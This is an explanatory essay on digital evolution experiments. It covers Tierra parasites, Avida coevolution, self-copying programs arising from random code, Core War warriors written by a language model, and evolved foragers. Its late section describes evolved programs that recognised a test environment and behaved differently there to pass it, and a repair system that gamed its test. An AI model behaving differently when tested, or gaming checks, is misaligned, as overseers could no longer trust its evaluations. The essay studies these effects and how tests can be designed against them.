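The first programs to take control of another program's processor were what Ray calls hyper-parasites. Neither the parasites nor the resistant hosts did this. One hyper-parasite was as long as the ancestor and differed from it in 19 instructions.

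When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code jumps into the hyper-parasite's own cycle of reproduction instead of returning control to the parasite. That cycle now includes a step that measures the hyper-parasite again and stores its location and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite.

The parasite loses all of its processor time, and the hyper-parasite gains a second processor. Only a program that runs another program's code can lose its processor time this way, so an ordinary host can lose only space to a hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

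The remaining populations were closely related, and social programs soon dominated them. One 61-instruction social program could copy itself only if a similar program lay just before it in memory. To measure itself again, it jumped to a mark at the end of a program instead of one at the beginning. The jump landed on that mark in its neighbour, and execution continued past the neighbour's end to the program's own first instruction.

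Neither program loses anything in this arrangement, because the neighbour's processor does no extra work. Ray thinks the arrangement's advantage was smaller size. The social programs were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their marks used three instructions instead of four. Shorter marks allow only eight different patterns, and he suggests that help from neighbours partly made up for this limit.

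Cheats then invaded the groups. A cheat of 27 instructions lay between two social programs, so a pointer running off the end of one arrived in the cheat instead of the next social program. The cheat stored its own location and length in the visiting processor and sent it back past the step where the social program would have measured itself. The social program's processor then copied the cheat.

Hyper-parasites take processor time from parasites, which lose their processors because they run a neighbour's copying code. Cheats also take processor time, but from social programs, which are vulnerable because they depend on what lies next to them in memory.

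The whole sequence took about a billion steps. Ray describes individual programs and doesn't report how many runs reached each stage, so his account is good evidence that such programs can evolve but little evidence of how often they do. He also saw three communities die out, and links all three extinctions to mutation. In two of them, the programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, so copying errors probably became too frequent. The third died out abruptly after he raised the rate.

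### Avida's parasites take a fixed share

Avida, the platform on which programs evolved to sleep, gives each program private memory, so a parasite like Tierra's cannot run its neighbours' code. Researchers who want to study parasites in Avida have to add them. In Avida's standard form, programs that solve logic problems receive extra processor time.

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used self-copying programs to study how parasites affect the evolution of their hosts. The hosts needed a resource to reproduce and could obtain it by performing any one of nine logic functions. A parasite could infect a host if the two had at least one function in common. It then received 80 per cent of the host's processor cycles and used them to copy itself.

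An infected host with only 20 per cent of its cycles left needs about five times as long to copy itself. An update is the time in which each host carries out 30 instructions on average. The ancestral host normally took 63 updates to copy itself, so an infected one would take about 315 if nothing else changed.

Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations without parasites and 50 with them, each for 500,000 updates. A population without parasites could reach 14,400 hosts. The researchers added 400 parasites to each of the other 50 populations after 2,000 updates. All hosts and parasites started with the simplest function, and harder functions brought no extra reward.

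The researchers measured a function's difficulty by how many NAND operations it needs. NAND is a logic operation that gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. The hardest function, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal. It needs at least five NAND operations, which take nearly 20 instructions working together. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without.

A host can escape a parasite by switching to a function that the parasite doesn't perform. The parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, so a host that returned to an old function was usually still open to infection. Otherwise, hosts might have alternated between two easy functions. Most hosts performed only one function, since each additional one exposed them to more parasites, and the function they performed became harder over time.

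Several further experiments support this explanation:

- When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with much simpler functions than hosts that still had parasites, though not as simple as those of hosts that had never had any.
- When they kept the mix of parasites fixed as it had been halfway through an earlier run, hosts evolved harder functions than without parasites, but not as hard as when the parasites could evolve too.
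- When they replayed the changing mix of parasites from an earlier run, the result was again in between. Change in the parasites was therefore not enough, and they had to respond to the hosts they were infecting.

The parasites, which took processor time from their hosts, eventually died out in 12 of the 50 populations. In 11 of those, the hosts had by then evolved one of the two hardest levels of function.

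This evidence is much stronger than Ray's because it comes from many repeated runs with controls. But it concerns how victims respond to losing processor time, and it can't show how programs begin taking it. Zaman and colleagues chose the 80 per cent share and the rule for infection. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, a study of pathogen invasions in Avida, ordinary programs there cannot evolve into pathogens.

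### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random bytes to see whether self-copying programs would appear without a hand-written one. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Their programming language, BFF, treats only ten of the 256 possible byte values as commands and ignores most of the rest.

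In each round, the simulation pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the combined code for a limited time. It then cuts the code in half and returns both parts to the soup. The simulation does not score programs, and no reaper deletes them. Memory is unprotected, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner.

A replicator in this world copies itself over its partner, erasing it and leaving two replicators. A program cannot take processor time from its partner, because the two share a single run. A replicator is also vulnerable, since half of the time it is in the second position, where the code in front of it may destroy it before it can copy itself.

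Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they added one handwritten replicator to each of a series of soups of random programs, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of them. On a grid where programs could interact only with others up to two cells away, replicators spread outward in a wave, and several kinds competed for space.

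About half of the runs produced a takeover even without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, have since revised that conclusion in *BFF*. Their test can recognise a single replicator, whereas the earlier work could detect replicators only once they had spread. The table shows how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first replicator.

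| How they produced the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 makes it easier for a program to line up a copy of itself with its partner's memory, because programs are 64 bytes long. Small random changes also worked. With the best of these mixtures, changing an average of one byte in 200 at each step produced a replicator after 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed. This fits older work recounted in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), in which John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search.

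A replicator must still interact with other programs to spread, because it can't replace a program it never touches. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could build up new code by combining copied pieces. Replicators still appeared under these limits but did not take over the soup. Overwriting other programs therefore seems to matter much more for displacing them than for producing replicators.

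A replicator in the soup has no further use for its partner, so it loses nothing by destroying it. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs can also overwrite one another, but they have limited energy for computing, interacting and reproducing. Strategies that did not destroy partners emerged and lasted, even when the programs had to solve tasks together to get energy. One likely reason is that a program that needs a partner to get energy loses a source of energy if it destroys that partner.

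### Core War and warriors written by a language model

The aim of Core War, a programming game from 1984, is to destroy other programs. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. Any warrior can read, run or overwrite any cell. A warrior's process stops if it tries to run a cell that contains only data. A warrior can therefore attack by writing data where its opponent is about to run code, and it wins by being the last one still running.

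Human players have written some warriors that scatter data cells across memory, others that search for the opponent before striking, and others that copy themselves to many places so they are harder to destroy.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write warriors and to modify existing ones in each round. An algorithm kept the best warrior of each type. It defined the types by how many parallel processes, or threads, a warrior started and how much memory it used. Each round's winner then joined the opponents that the next round's warriors faced.

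The score rewards both surviving and outliving others. A battle with N warriors is worth N points, spread evenly over its length, and at each moment the warriors still running share the points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1. If one destroys the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 and the loser gets 0.5. Removing a rival raises every survivor's share, as it does in the small capped populations described earlier. This experiment therefore rewarded attacks, unlike Tierra, where they emerged without a reward for them.

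Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them, so most had evolved to defeat one opponent. Programs that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7 per cent.

The researchers then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. Later winners did better on average against human-written warriors they had never faced, and one beat about 80 per cent of them. Winners from separate runs also performed increasingly alike against different opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. Training against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest produced 77 per cent fewer cases in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

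The best warriors tended to run many threads and use little memory. An opponent has to stop every thread to destroy such a warrior. Among warriors with few threads, those that used more of the memory did better. Kumar and colleagues treat this pattern as a rough guide because it is based on scores averaged across battles against different opponents.

The extra threads don't give a warrior more processor time, because Core War carries out one instruction per warrior at each step and a warrior's threads have to take turns. Destroying an opponent makes a warrior safer and earns it points, but doesn't make it run faster.

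### How far the rules determine what programs can take

Ray wrote that Tierra's operating system and instruction set would determine which interactions between programs were possible. A critic could go further and argue that researchers who report parasites have found only what they built into their systems. The table compares the rules of the four worlds.

| World | Access to another program's memory | How the world shares out processor time | What a program can take |
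|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | reading and running | one turn each, of a length that the researcher chooses | use of copying code, or control of a visiting processor |
| Avida with parasites | none | 80 per cent of an infected host's time goes to the parasite | processor time, in that fixed share |
| BFF soup | reading, running and overwriting | one shared run per pair | the partner's memory |
| Core War | reading, running and overwriting | one instruction per warrior per step | memory cells, and with them the opponent's survival |

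The objection is clearly right about what is possible. Tierra's parasites would disappear if programs could not run one another's code, and its hyper-parasites would then have nothing to capture. The objection also applies to finer settings, such as the length of a turn. If every program gets turns of 25 instructions, the ancestor, which needs 813 instructions per copy, takes about 33 turns. A parasite with the same small overhead needs about 460 instructions, or about 18 turns, so it reproduces almost twice as fast.

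If a turn is instead as long as the program, the ancestor gets 80 steps per turn and the parasite gets 45, so both need about 10.2 turns. The parasite is no longer faster, although it runs the same code as before.

Ray studied the relations between hosts and parasites in detail only in communities where the scheduler favoured short programs. When he made the scheduler neutral to program length, the communities shifted within one or two million steps from programs of about 80 instructions to programs of about 400 to 800. How common parasites are in Tierra may therefore depend heavily on how the scheduler treats program length.

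In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. The programs evolved both to replicate and to solve mathematical problems, and the problems influenced how the programs copied themselves.

Rules that allow a behaviour do not guarantee that it will arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. A handwritten replicator often took over a soup of SUBLEQ programs quickly, but none arose from random code, even after billions of runs. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, which they suspect is too long to arise by chance. A variant of the language allowed a replicator of 25 bytes, but none arose there either.

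The worlds also differ in how much their designers specified. In Avida, Zaman and colleagues wrote the transfer of processor time into the rules. Ray let programs run one another's code but did not write a parasite. The hyper-parasite's method of capturing a processor required several changes that he did not make.

The clearest case of a program exploiting a loophole in the rules comes from a run of 15 billion steps in which each program's turn was as long as its block of memory. At the end of the run, Ray found a program of 36 instructions that reserved 72 cells, leaving half of them empty but doubling its processor time. Handling the false length meant that copying took six steps per instruction instead of five, but because the program had twice as many steps available, this was equivalent to three.

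This empty space resembles the super-territories of Patel and colleagues, which are larger than their holders need. But here the unused half directly benefits its holder and reduces every other program's share of the real computer's time. Stricter memory protection would not stop the program, because it doesn't touch another program's code or capture its processor. Basing the length of a turn on the code a program copies, instead of the memory it reserves, would remove the advantage.

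## Greed, attack and displacement in evolved foragers

Simulated foragers have to move, find food and stay alive before they can copy themselves. Bejjani and colleagues evolved agents without any reward. Their worlds held more than 60,000 agents at a time, far more than in earlier studies.

### Foragers on a beach

A child inherits its parent's network with small random changes. It appears in the cell directly behind its parent and receives a fixed amount of the parent's supplies. The network has no memory and does not change with experience, so all adaptation happens between generations.

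Water that agents use returns to the landscape and flows downhill. Energy grows slowly on uneaten biomass and disappears when an agent spends it. Total biomass never changes, and every agent has to hold some, so biomass limits how many agents can live at once. An agent passes some of its biomass to each child and drops the rest where it dies.

On a map with a sea and a beach, agents that could not sense direction depleted their own food supply without any fighting. They multiplied in the water, but some wandered onto land, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass there. In a typical run on a map of 256 by 256 cells, the uneaten biomass on land nearly doubled within 50,000 steps. Too little remained in the water to support the population, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

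With a compass sense, some agents evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and counted it when the uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent below its peak. Each run lasted up to two million steps, with four runs per setting:

| Cells per side | Agents at start | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
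|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The starting number of agents mattered much less than map size. On the 256-cell map, populations that began with 128 agents mined as often as those that began with 8,192, because all of them reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. A larger set of 192 runs confirmed that map size affects survival. Populations on the 128-cell map died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512-cell map.

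Bejjani and colleagues asked whether a large map just averages out the luck of many small ones. They compared 4 large, 16 medium and 64 small worlds, with each set having the same total area and starting number of agents. Mining appeared in all the large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but unreliably in the small ones, so they rejected averaging as the explanation.

The large map may do better mainly because it has more places for a lucky mutation to occur, a simpler explanation that this test does not rule out. If the 512-cell map behaved exactly like sixteen 128-cell maps side by side, it would die out only if all sixteen did, and mining in a few of them could be enough to lower the total biomass on land by 10 per cent.

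### Killing in open water

In another set of runs, agents lived in an ocean and could attack. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three block in front of the attacker, which could then eat the supplies left where the victims died. A child appeared behind its parent, so the parent's attack missed its newest child unless one of them had moved or turned.

Bejjani and colleagues compared blind agents with agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch around them. The last column of the table is a rough benchmark that is not in their results. It gives the number of agents a randomly aimed attack would hit if the population were spread evenly over the map.

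| Cells per side | Sight | Average population | Attacks, share of actions | Kills per attack | Random benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | yes | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 256 | no | 2,473 | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 512 | yes | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 512 | no | 7,323 | 4.5% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | yes | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 | no | 22,788 | 6.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

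On the two larger maps, agents with sight attacked less often than blind agents and killed more per attack, which Bejjani and colleagues take as a sign of specialised predation. But populations with sight were also two to three times as dense, which weakens that reading because even a careless attack would hit more agents. Agents with sight killed only about a third more per attack than the benchmark of random aim. This comparison may understate their skill, since agents that can see may also avoid one another and so be harder to hit. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, which would explain why their kill rate was far above the benchmark on the 256-cell map.

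Killing was common in any case. On the 512-cell map, each agent with sight had a risk of being killed of about 1.1 per cent per step, calculated by multiplying the attack rate by the kills per attack. At that rate, attacks alone would kill half of any group within about 60 steps. For blind agents, the risk was about 1.7 per cent per step.

Attacks seem to have spread because they benefited the attacker, and better evidence that selection maintained them comes from runs in which they did less damage. When an attack took away only half of an agent's maximum health, kills per attack fell, as they would have even if behaviour had stayed the same. But the agents also attacked less often, spent more time moving and eating, and reached larger populations.

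Attacking could have helped agents either by giving them the victim's supplies or by leaving one fewer competitor nearby. An experimenter could separate these effects by making the supplies of killed agents vanish. If agents then attacked just as often, removing competitors would be the more likely reason.

Bejjani and colleagues do not report any territories, concealment or attacks that target particular kinds of agent. Agents inherit a body colour that others can see, so they could in principle learn to spare their relatives. Most settings had only four runs, and small rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the outcome even when a run is repeated with the same random seed.

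### When to leave a patch

An agent without a weapon can still hurt its competitors by eating too much. In *The Hunger Games*, Aubert-Kato, Witkowski and Ikegami (2015) evolved agents that searched a flat map for patches of food. The evolved strategies ranged from frugal to greedy, much like the doves and hawks of game theory, although the agents never chose between sharing and fighting.

Agents could show a range of greed because they could move. They moved both to compete for food and to get away from areas that had become unfavourable. An agent's greed therefore depended on how readily it left a patch, which it could do at any point from very early to very late. Leaving also kept the food there from disappearing.

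A patch with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. It holds at most 100 units, and whatever a forager leaves doubles before its next visit. Over four visits, a forager collects:

- 100 units if it always leaves 75 behind;
- 200 if it leaves 50;
- 150 if it leaves 25, because it gets 75 on the first visit and 25 on each of the others;
- 100 if it leaves nothing, all of it on the first visit.

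If no rival comes between visits, the greediest forager is ahead after one visit, level with the best after two and behind from the third. If a rival does come, it may eat the food left behind.

*Does Greed Help a Forager Survive?* models a lone forager that starves after too many steps without food. Its greed is how strongly it tends to step towards food when it has a choice. The forager's lifetime did not steadily rise or fall as greed increased. When it moved along a line, it lived exceptionally long if it strongly avoided food.

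*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) extends the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues to a world that never resets, where a little food also grows at random. The map has 80,000 cells and holds up to 1,000 agents, whose neural networks have memory. An agent reproduces after keeping its energy above a threshold for 140 steps.

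At first food was plentiful and most agents travelled widely. When it became scarcer, after about 200,000 steps, more agents stayed near one patch and waited for the food to spread. The two types then coexisted, whereas in the earlier world of Aubert-Kato and colleagues, one strategy had always taken over. Hamon and colleagues point out that Aubert-Kato's agents had simpler networks and reproduced according to a fitness score.

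Hamon and colleagues then put 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small test worlds. They looked at the 20-step periods when an agent had food in view and measured greed as the share of those periods in which it ate. Nine of the 50 were less greedy where food was plentiful, and the others showed no clear difference. When they let agents reproduce during the test, average consumption rose as new agents appeared, then fell as the group dispersed. This suggests that the presence of other agents made the restrained foragers greedier for a while, although the average may also include food that the new agents ate.

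Two features of the experiment favoured restraint. Each item of food added 1 unit of energy, up to a maximum of 3, so an agent with full reserves gained nothing by eating more. Three of the five runs also ended in collapse, and the detailed results come from one that survived, so they would exclude worlds in which greed destroyed the food.

### Crowding can reverse the winner

The sites in Liang and Brinkman's model never run out, so greed cannot use up the supply and agents compete only for room. In the sparse world described earlier, agents stayed on the best sites and usually left the second-best ones quickly to look for better ones.

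Liang and Brinkman then shrank the grid but kept the 500 agents, which had originally occupied 3 per cent of the sites. At 12 per cent occupancy, agents left second-best sites at a middling rate that varied widely, and at higher densities they evolved to stay on them, although the birth rate at each kind of site had not changed. At 94 per cent, there was so little room to move or give birth that the agents hardly evolved.

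Liang and Brinkman's fitness score for sparse worlds is the rate at which a group of agents with the same inherited numbers would grow if it never met other agents. The score correctly predicts that agents in sparse worlds should leave second-best sites if the best ones offer enough extra births, but in the crowded world agents with a lower score win.

Liang and Brinkman's equations showed that the restless agents fell behind at every density because agents that stayed on second-best sites had children immediately. In a sparse world, the restless agents caught up once they found the best sites, but in a crowded world others filled those sites first. Liang and Brinkman had first suspected that the restless agents lost because they kept searching for best sites that were already full, but the disadvantage began earlier.

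Under the equations for the crowded world, evolution does not steadily increase any score. At intermediate densities, agents with many different leaving rates coexisted for very long periods, so a behaviour can persist for a long time without being the best.

### Speed against accuracy

Competition can also change how carefully agents choose. A lone hermit crab can inspect an empty shell thoroughly, but one with a rival nearby may lose the shell if it hesitates. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, evolved 1,024 virtual agents that faced a similar choice. Each agent held an urn of known value and could draw noisy samples from another urn before choosing. The urns had average values of 1 to 4.

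With indirect competition, each agent chose alone and competed with others only for places in the next generation. With direct competition, two agents sampled the same third urn, and the game ended as soon as one decided. With extreme competition, each agent sampled its opponent's urn and could take it, leaving its own behind. Hintze and colleagues ran each version 100 times.

| Competition | Average payoff | Highest possible average |
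|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 3.12 | 3.33 |
| Direct | 3.01 | 3.125 |
| Extreme | 2.49 | 2.5 |

Agents under indirect competition took more samples when the samples were noisier. Under direct competition they did this less, and under extreme competition they decided after one sample, however noisy it was. The risk that the opponent would decide first outweighed the value of more information.

The payoff of 2.49, which Hintze and colleagues also cite, is weak evidence of bad decisions. It matches what random choice would give, but the two agents always split the same two urns, so their average is 2.5 whether they choose well or badly. Stronger evidence is that the evolved agents chose no better than random strategies when playing against them, while agents from the milder versions did better.

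The results show that selection can produce careful decisions when competition is modest and prevent them when competition is extreme. They don't show that modest competition is better than none, because agents in every version competed to reproduce. Pressure from other agents can also improve a skill it doesn't directly select for. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), digital prey that evolved alongside predators became better at finding food, apparently by reusing parts of the behaviour they had evolved to sense and escape predators.

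### Pushed out or just spread out

Bejjani and colleagues measured killing, the most direct form of displacement. It is harder to tell whether stronger agents push weaker ones into poorer areas, because foragers spread out even when no rival drives them away.

Suppose a rich patch supplies 90 units of food per step, a poor one supplies 30, and twelve foragers move freely between them. If nine settle on the rich patch and three on the poor one, each gets 10 and none would gain by moving. Biologists call this the ideal free distribution. In *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, Griffith and Yaeger repeatedly found that evolved agents came close to it. If five foragers instead kept the rich patch to themselves, they would get 18 each and the other seven about 4. Displacement would therefore show up as a difference in food per agent, since some agents use the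 poorer patch even without it.

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a survival game in the style of online role-playing games. Agents received a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. They did not inherit anything, but all members of a population shared one network. When a map had eight populations instead of one, the populations tended to use different regions.

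Suarez and colleagues interpret this as avoidance of competition. Their maps show where each population went but can't show whether it had less food as a result. They also note that clear separation depends on making encounters with other agents unfavourable. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) gives a similar account of the same experiments and adds that agents explored more of the map when there were more competitors.

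A preliminary study by Witkowski and Nitschke (2018), *The Dynamics of Cooperation versus Competition*, comes closer to linking behaviour to poor areas. An evolved network controlled how much gathered food each of the 1,000 agents shared. When food was patchy, but not when it was spread evenly, the population split into a more cooperative group on rich patches and a more competitive one on poor patches.

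Yet these agents moved at random, and their offspring appeared at random places, so no agent could choose to leave a rich patch or chase another away. More likely, competitive agents survived better on poor patches, or the agents' networks responded to poor conditions with competitive behaviour.

In Neural MMO, a close-range hit does 10 points of damage, enough to kill an agent in full health. The attacker takes one unit of food and one of water from the victim for each point of damage, so a hit yields as much food as two forest tiles. These attacks are poor evidence that agents learn to target the weak, because in the main combat experiments the game itself aimed each attack at the agent with the lowest health.

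### Losing by chance or to a better strategy

Lineages disappear even when they are no worse than their competitors. In a population of fixed size, some agents happen to leave no offspring, and the descendants of one agent eventually replace all the others. If every agent is equally good, a lineage that makes up a tenth of the population has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that survives.

Hintze and colleagues report that their whole population usually shared an ancestor from about 15,000 updates earlier. They replaced 1 per cent of 1,024 agents at each update. If chance alone had decided which lineages survived, the common ancestor would have been roughly 100,000 updates back on average. Selection must therefore have eliminated many of the lineages, although the speed of replacement alone doesn't show why.

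Aubert-Kato and colleagues ran a more direct test by saving populations that had evolved separately and putting them in one new world. Each strategy was stable as long as its population had the world to itself, but when the groups met, the same one consistently came to dominate. Its agents had finely tuned when to leave a patch, and they used the food without exhausting it. This is better evidence of displacement by a superior strategy than any single run, because the losing groups had been successful until they met the winner.

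The number of repetitions matters because, if two populations are equally good, one of them will win all four of four trials about one time in eight, but all ten of ten trials only about one time in 500. A useful control is to split one saved population into two labelled halves and let them compete. Any difference in their results shows how much luck or a better starting position can affect the outcome on its own.

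Suarez and colleagues ran a related test that they call a server merge. They trained agents in worlds with room for 16, 32, 64 or 128, then combined two groups and compared how long their members lived. Agents from the larger worlds always lived longer. But the larger worlds also had more separate populations, so the result doesn't show whether the number of rivals or their variety made the difference. The test measures individual survival rather than the replacement of one lineage by another, because no agent in the game has offspring.

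Later contests brought together agents from different developers. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes one in which 128 agents, controlled by separately submitted policies, foraged and fought. In the version that *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, agents can also collect equipment and trade on a market, so a high score is harder to attribute to better foraging or fighting.

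An agent can consistently outcompete others without having a better foraging strategy. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) evolved short programs that looked for food, moved and reproduced. In one setting, each agent died before it could carry out more than its first two instructions. A two-instruction program dominated at first, but after 20,000 generations longer programs displaced it, even though they carried out the same two instructions.

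The longer programs foraged no better than the short one, took nothing from it and never attacked it, but they outcompeted it because they were better protected from mutation. About one in every 30 offspring had a mutation at one random place in its program. The mutation always hit a working part in a program of two instructions, but only a tenth of the time in a program of 20, so more of the longer programs' offspring worked. When Stevenson changed the rule so that each instruction had its own chance of mutating, the longer programs lost their advantage.

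The winner of a trial between saved populations can also depend on the world in which they compete. In Liang and Brinkman's model, agents that leave second-best sites would beat agents that stay if the grid were sparse, but lose to them if it were crowded, so a trial at one density would identify the winner for that density only.

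## Hiding from tests and from competitors

A trial between saved populations is informative only if the organisms behave in it as they do elsewhere. Selection can favour organisms that don't. Suppose an experimenter removes every organism that copies itself quickly in a test. Organisms that are always fast die in the test, and organisms that are always slow lose to faster ones outside it. An organism that is slow in the test and fast outside it avoids both problems. This can evolve only if the organism can detect some difference between the two situations and a mutation ties its behaviour to that difference.

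Competitors can create the same pressure to hide as a test does. If foragers approach any light they see, a forager that glows everywhere except beside food keeps more of the food.

### Organisms that stopped copying under test

The clearest case of hiding from a test comes from Charles Ofria, who ran a digital evolution laboratory at Michigan State University. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a collection of unexpected results. Ofria was using Avida, a system in which digital organisms copy themselves faster if they perform certain tasks on numbers it supplies. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutation, and gains in copying speed would have obscured the effect.

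He therefore tried to block those gains. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It eliminated mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and kept the rest.

Copying rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. The system eliminated only mutants that were faster than their parents, so an organism that did not copy itself at all passed the test. In the main environment, where the numbers varied, it performed its tasks and copied itself quickly.

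In the version Ofria had told the science magazine Discover years earlier (2005), the organisms instead stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test, so they would lose their extra speed but could still copy themselves. This matters for test design because a rule that also rejected suspiciously slow mutants would catch organisms that stopped copying altogether but miss those that only gave up their extra speed.

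Ofria then drew the test numbers from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This removed the cue and helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time, apparently using the random inputs to decide when. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of skipping it during a single test, and so of passing.

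Losing half of the mutants sounds like a heavy price, but each survivor pays it once and keeps the benefit. Suppose an ordinary organism copies itself every 4 hours, and one that performs the task does so every 2 hours. An organism that performs the task half the time then needs about 3 hours on average. Start with 100 of each kind, test only the half-time performers, and assume that there is room to grow and that no further tests follow:

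| Time after the test | Ordinary organisms | Half-time performers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100 | 50 |
| 12 hours | 800 | 800 |
| 24 hours | 6,400 | 12,800 |

Repeating the test would help. An organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests only once in 1,024 attempts, but one that skips it a tenth of the time would pass all ten about 35 per cent of the time. Repetition would therefore favour smaller gains in speed but not prevent gains altogether.

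Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and eliminating, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because the system no longer relied on a separate test that an organism could recognise or pass by luck, and because even if a lineage gained some speed unnoticed, its descendants were still compared with its slower ancestors.

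The story is a first-hand anecdote and lacks most of the details a controlled study would report, such as the number of runs, how long each evasion took to evolve and the share of organisms that used it. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories through mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common such evasion is. Ofria is one of the many co-authors and was also the source for the magazine article, so the article doesn't independently confirm the story. It does show that he told much the same story soon after the events.

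The experimenter could easily run a controlled version by giving one set of populations the same test without ever eliminating any organisms. If those organisms also stopped copying when they received the test numbers, elimination would not be the cause. The experimenter could also supply the test numbers in the main environment. Organisms that recognised the numbers should stop copying there too.

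Other programs in the collection passed tests without telling them apart from ordinary use. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was supposed to fix a program that sorted lists, but it produced one that always returned an empty list. The test accepted this because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The program would do the same for any user, so trying it on a real list would expose it. The Avida organisms were harder to catch because their behaviour in the test did not show how they would behave outside it.

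### Robots that gave away less about food

The best evidence on concealment in repeated, controlled runs comes from *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009). The robots had tracks, a camera and a ring of blue lights, and evolved in a detailed physics simulation. A square arena 3 metres on a side held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it reached the paper disc under one of them.

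Over ten trials of 1,200 time steps, a robot gained a point for each step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison. Only eight of the ten robots in a group could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its own place.

A network with 33 connection weights controlled each robot's tracks and light. In each generation, the researchers took the best 200 of 1,000 robots, recombined and mutated their genomes, and randomly assigned the offspring to 100 new groups. They did this for 500 generations in each of 20 independent populations.

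In one version of the experiment, every robot had to emit blue light at random half of the time. The robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there, which concentrated blue light around it, and they then evolved to approach blue light. Mitri and colleagues call this light a cue, meaning information produced as a by-product of behaviour. They use "signal" for a trait that selection has shaped to control what others find out.

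In the other version, the use of the light could evolve too. To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by brightness. They then recorded the share of time p₁ to p₄ that the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. The index is:

I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ p ln p

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the light always shows the food's direction. In this version it peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The index would have that value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time.

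The index then dropped sharply until about generation 46. From generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near food than near poison. By the end, a robot at the food lit up about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent at the start. The average attraction to blue light, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.06 after generation 36, compared with 0.2 when the light was random.

The robots had working lights and used them more in other places, so an inability to signal does not explain why they stayed dark. The version with random light also shows how much information the robots would have given away if they had not changed the timing of their lights.

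### Why the light never disappeared

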